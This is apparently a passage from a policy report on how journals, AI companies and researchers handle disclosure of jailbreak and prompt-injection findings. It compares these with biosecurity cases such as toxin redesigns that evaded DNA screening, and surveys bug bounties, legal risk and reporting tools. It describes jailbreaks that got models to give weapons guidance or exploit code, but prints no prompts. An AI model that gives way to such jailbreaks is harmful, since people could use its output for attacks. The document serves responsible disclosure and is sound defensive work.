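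These two surveys are now about fifteen years old. By 2025, roughly half of the leading life science journals had a misuse policy, compared with 22% of leading AI journals. The rise since 2011 is smaller than it looks, because the earlier sample was random and the later figure covers only top journals, which have more staff and more reason to worry about misuse. The 2025 figures for the two fields are easier to compare because both cover leading journals. They show that an author who submits a jailbreak study to a leading AI journal is less likely to encounter a misuse policy than a virologist who submits to a leading life science journal.

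A committee of the US National Academies found in its 2017 report *Dual Use Research of Concern* (not the Springer policy with the same title) that there had been few detailed reviews of hazardous papers and few restrictions on them. It also noted that policy concentrates on formal publication, although scientists also share their results through posters, conference talks and preprints. Environmental Health Perspectives, the journal that ran Holtcamp's article, began checking submissions for dual-use potential in 2009 and had found none with such potential by June 2012.

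Screening for hazardous research need not take long. Holtcamp reports that NIH investigators screened 3,444 yearly progress summaries from 2009 and flagged about 100 (2.9%). Another group flagged 1.6% of 734 project registrations, then looked more closely and found none that anyone could readily use to harm the public. Jailbreak papers would be quicker to sort, because an editor can see whether a manuscript contains a prompt, but deciding what to do with one that does is harder.

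WHO's September 2025 meeting with publishers and editors covered the methods journals now use to handle hazardous papers: author declarations, expert review, and referral of difficult papers to someone more senior. Participants complained that definitions differ from place to place and that AI makes risks harder to assess. They also wanted better management of sensitive data and code, which biologists increasingly publish with their articles.

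### A drug-discovery model and a protein study

Some hazardous biology now consists almost entirely of data and code. In 2022 Fabio Urbina and colleagues at an American drug company, with two European experts on weapons control, reported that they had taken an AI model that normally steers drug designs away from toxicity and made it seek toxicity instead. Within six hours it had proposed some 40,000 molecules, including the nerve agent VX. They published the article in Nature Machine Intelligence as a warning and withheld material that would have helped a reader repeat the exercise. This did little to weaken the warning, because policymakers only need to know that the model produced such designs.

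A later team could not withhold so much, because other scientists needed its data to build defences. Laboratories order DNA from manufacturers that screen the orders for hazards. In late 2023 Bruce Wittmann and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft found that freely available AI tools could redesign known toxins so that this screening missed them. The first test used thousands of computer-generated variants of ricin, a plant poison, and the software at two large manufacturers failed to detect them. The researchers worked only on computers and made none of the proteins.

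They then treated the finding much as a security researcher treats a software flaw. They told a few trusted people, including officials at the White House science office, and worked with manufacturers on a fix. James Diggans of the DNA company Twist Bioscience helped widen the test to 72 proteins. Around July 2024, the team told an international association of DNA manufacturers about the weakness and the fix.

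Wittmann told Microsoft Research's podcast that the main screening systems had a patch within a week or two, but that the team then spent between a year and a half and two years working out what to publish and how. Some government agencies and biosecurity experts advised full openness, and others advised restraint. When the team submitted a manuscript that withheld sensitive details and explained why, the peer reviewers at Science asked for some of those details.

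Reviewers put the same pressure on the medical study in Nature Communications, where one wanted to know more about the adversarial samples. As a compromise, the Microsoft team proposed controlled access through an outside body, and Science accepted. The article appeared on 2 October 2025 with considerably more information than the December 2024 preprint.

### How the access scheme works

The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit, holds the restricted material. Before handing anything over, the authors asked what harm someone could do with each item and whether publishing it would change that risk. Tessa Alexanian, who works for IBBIS and co-wrote the paper, said this comparison let them make more of the material public.

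They divided the rest into three tiers. The lowest contains the redesigned protein sequences. The next adds a record of which sequences the screening software detected, so it would save an attacker more work. The highest contains the code, which a user could use to produce new sequences without assembling the tools.

Researchers who want any of this material apply to IBBIS with their name, affiliation and intended use, and a committee of biosecurity experts decides whether to grant access. Successful applicants sign an agreement that includes a promise not to share the material, according to Microsoft Research's *When AI Meets Biology*. Rejected applicants receive the reasons and can dispute them. People without a recognised institution can still apply if they explain why they have none. This is more generous than the terms in Lee and colleagues' prompt injection study, which limit access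 to editors and reviewers.

Under the scheme, the committee can release material when the danger has passed, and another trusted organisation can take over if IBBIS closes. Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment to pay for storage and reviews indefinitely. The bird flu papers had no such arrangement, because no agency would run the kind of plan that Science asked for in December 2011. Horvitz believes the scheme is the first case of a leading journal formally accepting tiered access for an information hazard.

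Horvitz and Alexanian describe the committee's task slightly differently. Horvitz writes that it ensures only legitimate scientists doing relevant research get access, while Alexanian says the designers thought mainly about what should exclude someone, and that most applicants should succeed. The difference will matter to someone with an unusual background or a critical purpose. A scientist who suspects that the paper overstates the danger has to request the evidence from IBBIS, which employs one author and receives money from another's employer. IBBIS could largely address that concern by publishing how many requests it receives and why it refuses any.

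### What would work for exploit prompts

The tiers translate to jailbreak studies quite easily.

| Protein study | Closest equivalent in a jailbreak study |
|---|---|
| Redesigned sequences | The prompts |
| Sequences with a record of which ones screening caught | Prompts with a record of which models they worked on |
| Code that produces new sequences | A program or model that writes new prompts |

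Researchers who study chatbots tend to overlook the middle row. Readers need to know how often each product failed, and they may need examples of the prompts, but they seldom need a file that matches every prompt to its result. A team could print the overall rates and a mixed set of prompts, then share the matching file only with people who apply. Anyone could still test the prompts again, though it would take some time.

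Other parts of biology's oversight system depend on conditions that jailbreak research lacks. The 2012 policy worked through government grants, and the US government has also used research money to encourage DNA companies to screen their orders. A psychologist can study jailbreaks with a chatbot subscription and no grant. Unless a university or funder takes an interest, the journal may be the first institution able to influence what is disclosed, and a preprint can make the findings public before the journal sees them.

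No one could draw up a list of dangerous prompts to match the policy's 15 agents, because a user can reword a prompt endlessly. The policy's list of seven effects is a better model. Editors can't say in advance which wording is hazardous, but they can ask what a prompt makes a model produce, and treat instructions for a weapon or encouragement to self-harm more strictly than an insult. Such lists will have gaps, as the horsepox case showed, so editors would still need room to act on unforeseen hazards.

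Expert boards would be easier to replace for jailbreak papers. Reviewing the bird flu papers required virologists with access to classified intelligence. For most jailbreaks, an editor needs someone who can test whether the prompt still works and judge whether it gives attackers anything new. A computer scientist could often do that in a day. Jailbreaks that produce information about weapons are an exception, because a chemist or biologist must also judge whether the model's answer is dangerous.

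Biology also has a second safeguard that many jailbreaks lack. Alexanian points out that a biological design can't do harm until someone makes it, and that DNA manufacturers can check it at that stage. Someone who jailbreaks a chatbot to get instructions for a poison must still buy the chemicals, but a false article about vaccines is ready to use as soon as the chatbot writes it.

Withholding a jailbreak prompt protects people less than withholding a virologist's methods, because an attacker may find similar wording in an evening, whereas the bird flu experiments took expert teams, animals and secure laboratories. It also hinders defenders less. Health officials in many countries might have needed the bird flu details to recognise a dangerous strain, and nobody could name them all in advance, but the people who can repair a commercial chatbot mostly work for one company, and the author can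 send them the prompt. Open-weight models are closer to bird flu in this respect, since every hospital that runs its own copy may need the prompt to test it.

The Microsoft team's eighteen months of deliberation would be far too long for most prompts, because the model's developer would probably have replaced the model by then, perhaps twice. A permanent endowment for each paper would also be excessive. Several journals could instead share one archive, whose staff would test the prompts every few months and release those that no longer worked on any model in use. Prompts that work on downloadable models might have to stay in the archive much longer.

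## Reporting a jailbreak to an AI company

A researcher can withhold a jailbreak prompt from readers and still send it to the company that can fix the model, if the company accepts such reports. AI developers pay well for some kinds of flaw. Pogorelec (2026), in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*, reports that OpenAI now offers that sum for exceptional critical findings. Most bounty programmes exclude jailbreaks, and the exceptions mainly cover weapons and hacking, so a doctor who gets a chatbot to give false dosing advice will find much less on offer.

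### What OpenAI and Anthropic accept

In March 2026, OpenAI opened a public bounty for safety problems, alongside its older one for security flaws. The new programme excludes jailbreaks but covers some prompt injections (OpenAI, 2026). A prompt injection qualifies if it hijacks another person's AI agent (an assistant that can act on its user's behalf), makes the agent do something harmful or leak sensitive information, and works at least half the time.

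OpenAI handles jailbreaks related to biological weapons through a private programme, which became permanent in July. The programme pays $50,000, twice the earlier reward, for a universal jailbreak, meaning one that works across a wide range of harmful requests (OpenAI, 2026). Applicants give their name, affiliation and experience, and those accepted sign a non-disclosure agreement. Under OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026), the agreement covered all prompts, outputs, findings and communications. An academic who entered on those terms would need OpenAI's consent to publish the work.

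Anthropic also runs a private bounty for jailbreaks that get a model to help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The task in a round announced in 2025 was to break safeguards that the company had not yet released. The bounty's terms, as Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote them, forbid participants from disclosing any jailbreak, "even resolved ones", without express consent.

Everyone else can email Anthropic. In its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, last updated in February 2025, the company excludes tests of its models but invites reports of jailbreaks and other safety issues, with enough detail for staff to replicate them. The May 2026 terms of its public bug bounty include the same invitation but give a different address, so a careful reporter might write to both. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that a researcher outside the bounty programmes has nowhere safe to send a weapons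 jailbreak. That seems too strong for Anthropic, though a reporter may not get an answer. The company promises to acknowledge reports of technical vulnerabilities within three business days, but it is unclear whether this promise extends to jailbreaks.

Both sets of terms support a researcher's right to publish and to tell other companies about similar flaws. They also ask the researcher to wait for written notice from Anthropic before publishing, but set no deadline for that notice. When Anthropic finds flaws in other people's software, it normally aims to share details publicly after 30 days for the most serious flaws and 45 days for the rest, or after a patch is out. A researcher with a journal article on the way could reasonably propose the same timetable in the first email.

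### How the Fable 5 dispute opened a channel

Anthropic is more open about jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks because of a dispute in the summer of 2026. On June 9 it released Fable 5 together with Mythos 5, a version of the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, available only to selected partners. Researchers at Amazon then found a way past Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw.

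The US government learned of Amazon's report and on June 12 imposed export controls on both models. Anthropic had to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own non-citizen staff, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Restores Claude Fable 5 After U.S. Lifts Jailbreak-Linked Export Controls* (2026). The company could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The law firm Greenberg Traurig described the order as the first known use of its kind of US export controls.

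Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that the jailbreak gave attackers nothing new, because every other model the company tested, including the small Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration code. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but it still trained a classifier to block the technique, and the government lifted the controls on June 30. Fable 5 returned the next day under what Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called a "fragile truce". The new classifier also blocks harmless requests from programmers more often. A similar classifier for self-harm prompts could turn away people asking for help, so a psychologist who reports a self-harm jailbreak might usefully include examples of conversations the company should not block.

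Anthropic then opened a programme for reporting cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 on HackerOne, a platform that manages bounties for companies. Anthropic also said it was setting up a team to monitor its main submission channels around the clock, promised to notify the government of significant jailbreaks, and began work on its severity scale. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, the HackerOne programme pays nothing, but anyone can submit without signing a confidentiality agreement. Researchers may publish once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic, and may report the same jailbreak to other companies.

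Barton-Cooper and Gleave conclude that outside pressure, more than the severity of the risk, explains why Anthropic is open about cyber jailbreaks and secretive about weapons. The timing supports their conclusion. Another possible reason is that instructions for a chemical weapon stay dangerous after the company fixes the model, whereas a software flaw loses most of its danger once users install a patch. That would justify keeping the model's answers secret, but it would hardly justify forbidding a researcher to mention that a jailbreak existed and that the company has fixed it.

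### Google, Meta and SpaceXAI

Google has excluded jailbreaks from its bounties since it first published rules for AI flaws (Google, 2023). Those rules also excluded harmful answers already available online. In October 2025 the company launched a separate bounty for AI products, which pays up to $20,000 before bonuses for the worst attacks and also excludes jailbreaks.

SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* quotes Google as saying that a reward programme is not "the right format for addressing content-related issues". Its reason is that the programme exists to bring in reports of security and abuse problems and to reward them promptly. Google wants people to report bad content through the feedback tools inside each product, with details of the model and the context.

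A company that paid for every rewording of a prompt might pay for the same weakness many times, which is a fair argument against paying for jailbreaks. But Google could decline to pay and still offer a channel where a reporter can explain a method and get a reply, as Anthropic does for cyber jailbreaks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried two of Google's feedback tools. One was a thumbs-down button with a choice of labels, which produced no acknowledgement. The other was a form for reporting illegal content, which carried a warning that Google might take no action. Neither had a place to describe how the jailbreak worked.

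The Future of Life Institute's 2025 comparison of AI companies, *Indicator Bug Bounties for Model Vulnerabilities*, reported that Meta's bounties covered only privacy and security problems, such as the extraction of training data. In August 2026, Barton-Cooper and Gleave still listed Meta among the developers that exclude jailbreaks.

SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, also excludes jailbreaks from its bounty but gives an email address for reporting problems with its models. Barton-Cooper used it in October 2025 to report a universal jailbreak. He attached screenshots of several harmful replies, including redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon. He received only an automated response. The company may have acted without telling him, and the developers who never answered the BMJ team may have done the same. Still, a doctor who reports false cancer advice has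 little reason to expect a reply from a person when evidence about a chemical weapon did not get one.

### Where a health finding fits

Anthropic's email addresses are the easiest fit for a finding about medical misinformation or self-harm, since the company invites reports of safety issues in general. OpenAI's public safety bounty is also a possibility, because OpenAI may reward flaws outside the listed categories, case by case, if they create "direct paths to user harm" and the company can take specific steps to fix them.

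A psychologist whose prompts lead a chatbot to encourage self-harm could probably meet the first condition. The second is harder to meet because she may know which turn in the conversation weakens the safeguards without knowing what OpenAI should change. Medical misinformation is less likely to meet either condition. A false article about sunscreen harms people who later read it, and OpenAI excludes jailbreaks that return information people can easily find with a search engine, which includes many false health claims. Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* have also treated factually inaccurate answers as out of scope.

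Professional evaluators also classify flaws in a way that may leave health findings under weaker disclosure rules. Transluce, an organisation that tests AI systems, gives developers advance notice of security vulnerabilities under its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*. The policy defines these as flaws that malicious people could exploit for concrete, near-term harm and that have a feasible technical fix, including universal jailbreaks. It classes most other problems with a model's conduct, including those that affect users' wellbeing, as "behavioral flaws". A chatbot that encourages a distressed user to self-harm could fall into that group, although the danger is immediate and requires no attacker.

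| Channel | What it takes | Terms on secrecy | Medical misinformation or self-harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, public safety bounty | Hijacked agents and other abuse risks, no jailbreaks | Not stated in the announcement | Self-harm possible, case by case |
| OpenAI, private biology bounty | Universal jailbreaks, by application | Non-disclosure agreement | No |
| Anthropic, private weapons bounty | Universal jailbreaks, by application | No disclosure without consent, even after a fix | No |
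| Anthropic, cyber jailbreak programme | Cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5, from anyone | Publication after agreeing the timing | No |
| Anthropic, safety email | Jailbreaks and other safety issues | None stated for jailbreaks | Yes |
| Google, in-product feedback | Bad content, with no place for the method | None reported | Yes, as single replies |
| Meta, bug bounty | Privacy and security flaws | Not checked | No |
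| SpaceXAI, safety email | Problems with its models | Not checked | Apparently |

Companies may respond to a report even when their official channel is unsuitable. Schoene and Canca wrote to four companies about self-harm prompts, and all four acknowledged the message. Personal contacts also help. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say they have had to approach people they know on the relevant teams to get attention for their findings. Few doctors know anyone on such a team, though a computer scientist at the same university might.

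### The case for a clearing house

Barton-Cooper and Gleave, who wrote the August 2026 account, both work in the field and argue for reform. Barton-Cooper manages research at MATS, an AI safety non-profit, and has found serious jailbreaks himself. Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for developers including OpenAI. People who do this work would gain from paid channels that stay open all year. However, their description of OpenAI's secrecy terms matches the company's own wording, and Gleave's complaints about access are more persuasive because he has access himself. He says that developers listen to FAR.AI but dispute how serious a finding is, set their own timetable for repairs and do not guarantee action.

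Their explanation for why companies stay silent is weaker. They suggest that a developer may fear creating a record of known dangers that plaintiffs could use to show negligence. As evidence that liability worries the industry, they point out that OpenAI testified in April 2026 for a bill limiting liability for mass harm, then retreated from that position. This shows that OpenAI cared about lawsuits, but not that any company ignored a report because of them. An unanswered email is also a record that a plaintiff could find.

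Their proposal has two parts. Companies would first make four changes on their own:

- Confidentiality agreements would be narrower, and would allow researchers to tell governments and other affected developers.
- Each company would publish the standard by which it grades jailbreaks, ideally with an appeal to an independent expert.
- Reporting channels would stay open all year and cover many kinds of harm.
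- Companies would regularly share jailbreak data and remedies with one another.

Later, an independent clearing house would take over much of the work. It would verify submitters' identities, grade each jailbreak, notify every affected company and the relevant government bodies at the same time, and hold the finding under a limited embargo. When the embargo ended, it would help the researcher publish, pay a bounty from money the developers contributed, and release figures on how long repairs took.

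A single place to report would save a good deal of work for a doctor with one finding about five chatbots. Much would depend on how it graded reports. The two authors name weapons and cyberattacks as harms the channels should cover, and suggest drawing on an existing biosecurity standard. A clearing house that used only such standards might give a health disinformation prompt the lowest grade and review it last, so somebody with clinical knowledge would need to help write the standard.

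### Legal risk and safe harbour

Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that developers' usage policies forbid people to probe for harmful outputs, so a researcher who reports a jailbreak may be documenting their own breach of contract. The most likely penalty is the loss of an account, which is less frightening than a lawsuit but could still ruin a study halfway through its data collection.

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, an American law that makes it an offence to access a computer without authorisation, adds some uncertainty. The Supreme Court narrowed the act in 2021, when it ruled that people who are entitled to information on a computer do not break the law merely by obtaining it for an improper purpose. In 2022 the Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to bring charges over good-faith security research. Neither the ruling nor the policy was about chatbots, and the policy does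 not stop a company from suing.

The Digital Millennium Copyright Act prohibits bypassing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works. In 2024, the Copyright Office denied researchers an exemption to test AI models for bias and other harmful output. It reasoned that an exemption would not help because the researchers' difficulties came from the companies' control of their own platforms. This somewhat eases the copyright concern for a psychologist who finds a jailbreak, but the company could still suspend her account.

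In March 2024, a group led by Shayne Longpre of MIT asked AI companies to promise not to sue good-faith researchers or suspend their accounts. A year later, *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (Longpre and Appel, 2025) introduced a broader plan from 34 authors in machine learning, law, security, social science and policy. The plan added standard flaw reports and a centre to coordinate disclosure. HackerOne, which has a commercial interest because it runs bounties, supported the plan in *HackerOne Joins Call for Action on AI Third-Party Evaluation and Flaw Disclosure* (Cohen and Sherrets). Longpre told Myers, who wrote about the plan for Stanford, that companies would have to change their policies for it to work.

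Anthropic promises not to take legal action against people who research and disclose vulnerabilities in accordance with its disclosure policy, but this safe harbour is incomplete. The policy excludes adversarial testing of models, so a psychologist who emails a jailbreak at the company's invitation may not be protected. The promise also does not mention researchers' accounts. Anthropic invites researchers who are unsure to write to it before they start.

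Companies have reason to be wary of broader promises, because a criminal whose account they suspend could claim to have been doing research. A company often cannot tell from prompt logs alone whether a user is a psychologist testing self-harm safeguards, a person in danger, or someone who means to hurt another person. This is presumably why Anthropic keeps "final and sole discretion" over who counts as acting in good faith. The objection is much weaker if the promise covers only researchers who identify themselves first, rather than anyone who invokes it afterwards. Anthropic's public bug bounty already requires testers to open accounts with a HackerOne email address and to label their requests with their username. A university could register a study's accounts similarly.

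### FLARE-AI and official channels

In July 2026 researchers from several American universities and other organisations released FLARE-AI, a free online tool for reporting flaws in any general-purpose AI system. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) first compared 12 existing reporting systems. Only three accepted anonymous reports. One form had seven fields and another had 53. The researchers found little evidence that developers pass reports on to competitors whose models might have the same weakness, so a researcher has to fill in a separate form for each company.

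A reporter using FLARE-AI first states whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intentions could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. The tool does not accept such material because even possessing it can be illegal. The answers determine which questions come next. Only six fields are compulsory. The reporter can download the finished report and send it privately, or choose recipients from a list of developers, government agencies, coordinating bodies and public databases.

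The form also has fields for details that reporters might not think to include. Developers told the team that they need to know the model's version, how the user accessed it and in which country, but most existing forms collect little beyond the model's name. These details matter because products built on the same model can give different results, as two GPT-4 products did in the BMJ study.

One possible recipient is the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University. According to the university's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, the centre's experts review each report from FLARE-AI. If they think it warrants action, they arrange disclosure with the affected developers and with other firms that build on the same model. They can also give the flaw an official identification number and publish a notice. This is close to the clearing house that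 Barton-Cooper and Gleave want, although the centre cannot force a developer to take part.

*AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) describes its flaw-reporting tool as a demo that delivers reports only to the few organisations that have agreed to receive them. For now, a doctor should probably use the tool to write the report and then also email the developer.

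Anyone can fill in the form, and it accepts every kind of flaw, so a finding on medical misinformation is eligible. But people outside computing may not hear of it. Longpre and colleagues found that many AI researchers did not know about the existing channels, and doctors and psychologists are unlikely to be better informed. The team consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, including AI developers, universities and bounty platforms, but none from a hospital, medical society or journal publisher. The people who tested early versions on real flaws were security researchers, and even they had trouble with some of the terms.

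A health researcher should also check the list of recipients before sending a report. The tool selects some recipients in advance, and these can include public-facing incident databases. If the report contains a working prompt, a database might publish it before the company has fixed the model.

Official rules in Europe do not solve this problem. The EU's AI Act requires companies that provide high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents to the authorities, but only after something has gone wrong. FLARE-AI does not prepare reports for the EU's AI Office or other regulators. In Britain, the National Cyber Security Centre and the AI Security Institute have supported disclosure programmes for ways around AI safeguards, but their advice is mainly for the organisations that would run them. A British psychologist who found a jailbreak would still have to find the right contact address at each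 company.

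## Guidance that covers more than one field

A journal editor deciding what to print needs different advice from a researcher who wants to warn a developer. If the editor's field has no rule on exploit prompts, the obvious place to look is the Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), a membership organisation that advises journals and publishers in all disciplines.

### COPE's standards and cases

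COPE has twice changed how firmly it instructs its members. In 2017 it replaced its Code of Conduct for editors with a shorter document, the Core Practices. COPE explained in *Background to why the Code of Conduct for Journal Editors has been replaced with the Core Practices* that people could take the old name as "quasi legal", although COPE has "no statutory or regulatory powers". Members later complained that the Core Practices were not clear or specific enough. According to The Scholarly Kitchen's *New Guidance from COPE* (2026), COPE had brought back a Code of Conduct by August 2026 as "a formal set of mandated standards". It also has new Core Principles, which should help it find gaps in its guidance.

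A rule on exploit prompts in COPE's code would apply to member journals in medicine, psychology and law. However, COPE's public discussion of AI has mostly been about other topics. The Scholarly Kitchen's *From Detection to Disclosure* (2025) describes a 2025 forum on whether authors, reviewers and publishers should disclose their use of AI tools, even when they only use them to polish a review.

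COPE also publishes cases that members have brought to its Forum for advice. In one, a journal had published genetic profiles that could put research participants at risk, and the data were then taken down. The journal asked what else it could do for vulnerable populations. The Forum praised the journal's existing precautions, which included extra ethics documents and advice from specialist chief editors, but noted that there are limits to what a journal can realistically do.

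The danger in that case was that readers could misuse accurate data, just as they could misuse a working jailbreak prompt. But the journal could ask whether the participants had consented to publication. A jailbreak study often has no participants, so its editor would need another reason to intervene.

### Rules for hazardous data

COPE's most useful guidance for a jailbreak paper is about datasets. In 2021, COPE helped FORCE11, an organisation concerned with how scholars share research, set up a working group on the ethics of publishing data. Upstream's *Flowcharts from the F11 COPE Data Publishing Ethics Working Group* lists the group's members as representatives of data repositories, journals, researchers, libraries and university research integrity offices.

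FORCE11 and COPE's *Recommendations for the handling of ethical concerns* extend the idea of dual-use research well beyond biology. People who submit data "across all research disciplines" should know about dual-use concerns and take steps to minimise misuse. A repository may ask them how they have reduced the risk, and it should reserve the right to redact or remove data that breach the guidelines. A file of jailbreak prompts deposited with a paper is a dataset, so the recommendations apply to it whatever the researcher's field.

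The group's chapter on hazards, *Risk*, gives an example close to the medical disinformation studies: data that, if misused, "may undermine trust in science or clinical evidence", as in anti-vaccination campaigns. Under Springer's dual-use clause, an editor has to argue that vaccine falsehoods are a significant threat to public health, whereas FORCE11 and COPE already list that kind of harm.

FORCE11 and COPE's *Concerns about risk (e.g. potential harm or privacy breach)* (2023) is a flowchart for data not yet published. When someone raises a concern, the journal or repository judges how serious and well founded it is, asks the author to respond, and may consult an expert. If the concern remains, the journal or repository can restrict access, ask for a version without the worrying data, or reject the dataset. An editor who wants to redact a set of prompts or restrict access to them can therefore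 cite this procedure.

The procedure's weakness is that it starts only when somebody raises a concern. None of the reviewers in the two peer review files raised one about misuse, so the procedure would never have started for those papers. The journal should also notify anyone who hosts related content, such as a preprint server, but FORCE11 and COPE do not mention the company whose product is at risk.

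FORCE11 and COPE let a journal or repository take published data offline while it investigates. If it removes the file for good, the old link should lead to a page stating only that a record once existed, since an explanation could send readers looking for copies. This process is much quicker than anything ICMJE offers for articles, which it thinks journals should almost never remove. An editor who publishes working prompts should therefore keep them in a file separate from the article. The file should not have an open licence, because authors cannot revoke one, and people who had copied the prompts could keep sharing them under its terms.

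The recommendations are voluntary, but a repository can make them binding on its own users. Puebla and Lowenberg (2021) drafted a template policy for the working group. It lets a repository remove data or restrict access during an inquiry, and authors who deposit prompts in a repository that has adopted it accept those terms.

### The Partnership on AI's publication norms

The Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose partners include technology companies and research groups, published a white paper that approaches the problem from a machine learning perspective. It makes six recommendations for individual researchers, research leaders, and conferences and journals. Much of the supporting material dates from about 2020, when NeurIPS had just begun to ask authors about the social impact of their work. It covers the release of data, models and code, but does not discuss jailbreak prompts.

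Partnership on AI's rough plan for delayed publication includes a role for journals. Under the plan, authors add a note to their submission saying that they are considering a delay and asking the reviewers for an opinion. If the journal accepts the paper, the authors can ask it to hold the article until a particular date, and may withdraw the paper if the journal refuses. They also enter the paper in a log that they can show to employers, so that they don't lose credit because of the delay.

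The organisation describes several kinds of delay, two of which suit jailbreak papers well. In a timed release, authors announce a date in advance. In an evented release, they wait for a specific event, such as the retirement of the last model on which a prompt works. A timed release is better for the article because a company cannot keep extending the delay, while an evented release is better for the prompts because nobody knows in advance when they will stop working.

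The main difficulty the Partnership saw in borrowing coordinated disclosure from computer security was that it is often unclear whom to notify. For example, a fake video exploits the limits of human eyesight, which has no maintainer to notify. Jailbreaks of commercial chatbots mostly avoid this problem because the chatbot has an owner.

The Partnership leaves open whether researchers, their organisation or someone else should judge the danger, and points out that researchers rarely have training in risk assessment. It suggests a pool of technical specialists, social scientists and ethicists who would sign confidentiality agreements and advise authors or peer reviewers. Such a pool could help a psychology editor a great deal, but the Partnership offers it only as an idea.

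### WHO and the publishers

WHO's *Questions and answers on governing dual-use research* (February 2026) acknowledges that there is no international standard for weighing the risks and benefits of dual-use research. Many journals make their own assessments, but not consistently. WHO refers editors to a checklist in its 2022 *Global guidance framework for the responsible use of the life sciences*. That framework is for biology and related fields, so a psychiatrist who has tested a chatbot would have to apply it by analogy.

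At WHO's September 2025 meeting with publishers and editors, including a preprint publisher, participants wanted journals to be more consistent with each other in assessing such papers. They also discussed the weaknesses that other publication routes create.

Editors at an earlier meeting doubted that one dual-use policy could suit every journal, according to Science Editor. They also left open whether a journal that rejects a dangerous paper should warn the next journal that receives it. Many thought it unwise to contact an author's institution unless they suspected fabrication, falsification or plagiarism. FORCE11 and COPE, however, suggest considering such contact when they advise rejecting a dataset. An editor worried about a jailbreak can therefore find support both for contacting the author's institution and for not doing so.

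PLOS, which publishes journals in several sciences, has a simpler instruction. Its *Publication Ethics* lists when editorial board members should pause a review and contact the journal office, including when there is a risk that people could misuse the study for harmful purposes. An editor who has never heard of dual-use research can apply that wording. But the fuller policy has "Biosecurity" in its title, so board members may still assume it is only for biologists.

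Publishers have already used controlled access for one of their own documents. In July 2025, COPE and STM, an international association of scientific publishers, issued two guides to special issues, a format that dishonest guest editors had exploited. COPE's guide is public, but only members of certain organisations can read STM's, which contains step-by-step advice on vetting guest editors and auditing their work. STM's *New Resources on Best Practices for Guest-Edited Collections* explains that access is restricted because bad actors could use the details to get round journals' checks. COPE's *Guest edited collections guidance* (2025), a mailing to its members and subscribers, repeats the warning.

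Authors could divide a jailbreak paper in the same way, putting the finding in the article and the working detail in a restricted file. Publishers that have done this to protect their own journals would have little reason to object to it in principle.

The table compares the guidance on the points that matter most for an exploit prompt.

| Guidance | AI prompts | Notice to the vendor | Who assesses the hazard | Whom it binds |
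|---|---|---|---|---|
| COPE's 2026 Code of Conduct | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | COPE members |
| FORCE11 and COPE, on dual use and risk | Not mentioned, though a file of prompts is a dataset | Not mentioned | The journal or repository, with an expert if it wants one | Nobody, until a journal or repository adopts it |
| Partnership on AI | Not mentioned | A question for authors to consider | Left open | Nobody |
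| WHO, 2026 answers | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Editors and others, with checklists | Nobody |
| PLOS, advice to board members | Not checked | Not checked | Board members alert the journal office | PLOS journals |

### An invented submission to a medical journal

An invented example shows how these rules would work together. On 1 February, a psychiatry team discovers that a prompt can make two current chatbots from different companies tell people with bipolar disorder to stop their medication immediately. On 1 March, the team submits a paper to a medical journal that follows ICMJE. The journal accepts it on 1 July and schedules publication for 1 September.

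The team had first asked its university's ethics board for approval. The board correctly replied that it had nothing to review because the study had no participants. The team reports this in its methods section. A university could give its board a few questions to ask about security flaws and a standard procedure for reporting them, but this one has not.

The journal then asks for a reporting checklist with items on prompts. The authors put the exact wording of the prompts in a supplementary file and refer to it on the checklist. This also meets ICMJE's request for prompts "where applicable", but so far nobody has asked whether readers should have them.

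Two psychiatrists and a statistician review the paper. They ask for a third chatbot, a better way of grading the answers and more detail about how the team developed the prompt. None of them tests the prompt, because that would mean typing part of a confidential manuscript into a commercial product. One psychiatrist is uneasy about the supplement and says so in private comments to the editor. The editor could order a redaction but has no policy on prompts and assumes the ethics board has dealt with the issue.

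The team thinks of warning the two companies only after the paper's acceptance. Doing so now requires the editor's agreement, and even if the editor agrees the same day, the companies will have only 62 days before publication. They would have had 212 days if the team had written to them on 1 February. Lent and colleagues recommend 60 to 90 days, so the late warning meets their minimum only if slow replies in July delay it by no more than two days.

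On 1 September the journal posts the supplement. The university's press office wants an example that newspapers will quote, and its paraphrase reveals the prompt. The journal's embargo determines when reporters can publish, but nobody checks the wording of the press release.

### The same paper at a security conference

If the team had submitted to IEEE S&P, it would normally have had to tell both companies by the rebuttal deadline and discuss possible misuse in the paper. If a reviewer had flagged the prompt, the programme chairs would have decided what to do about it.

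The conference has therefore made somebody responsible for the decision, provided that a reviewer notices the prompt. Security reviewers would know whether the technique was new, but they may misjudge the harm because they might not know how dangerous it can be to stop lithium suddenly. A psychiatrist would recognize that danger immediately but might not know whether the prompt was already widely available online.

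At the medical journal, nobody broke a rule, and nobody had the job of deciding whether to print the prompt.

The two venues' requirements also conflict if a paper moves between them. A team that has prepared for the journal will have a full set of prompts ready to publish and may have told no one about the finding. If the conference then rejects the paper and the team returns to a medical journal, following a checklist may lead the team to print wording it had withheld. The Partnership on AI anticipated a similar problem, in which researchers withhold training data for safety and a conference rejects their paper because it requires all data to be public.

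### A version that both could accept

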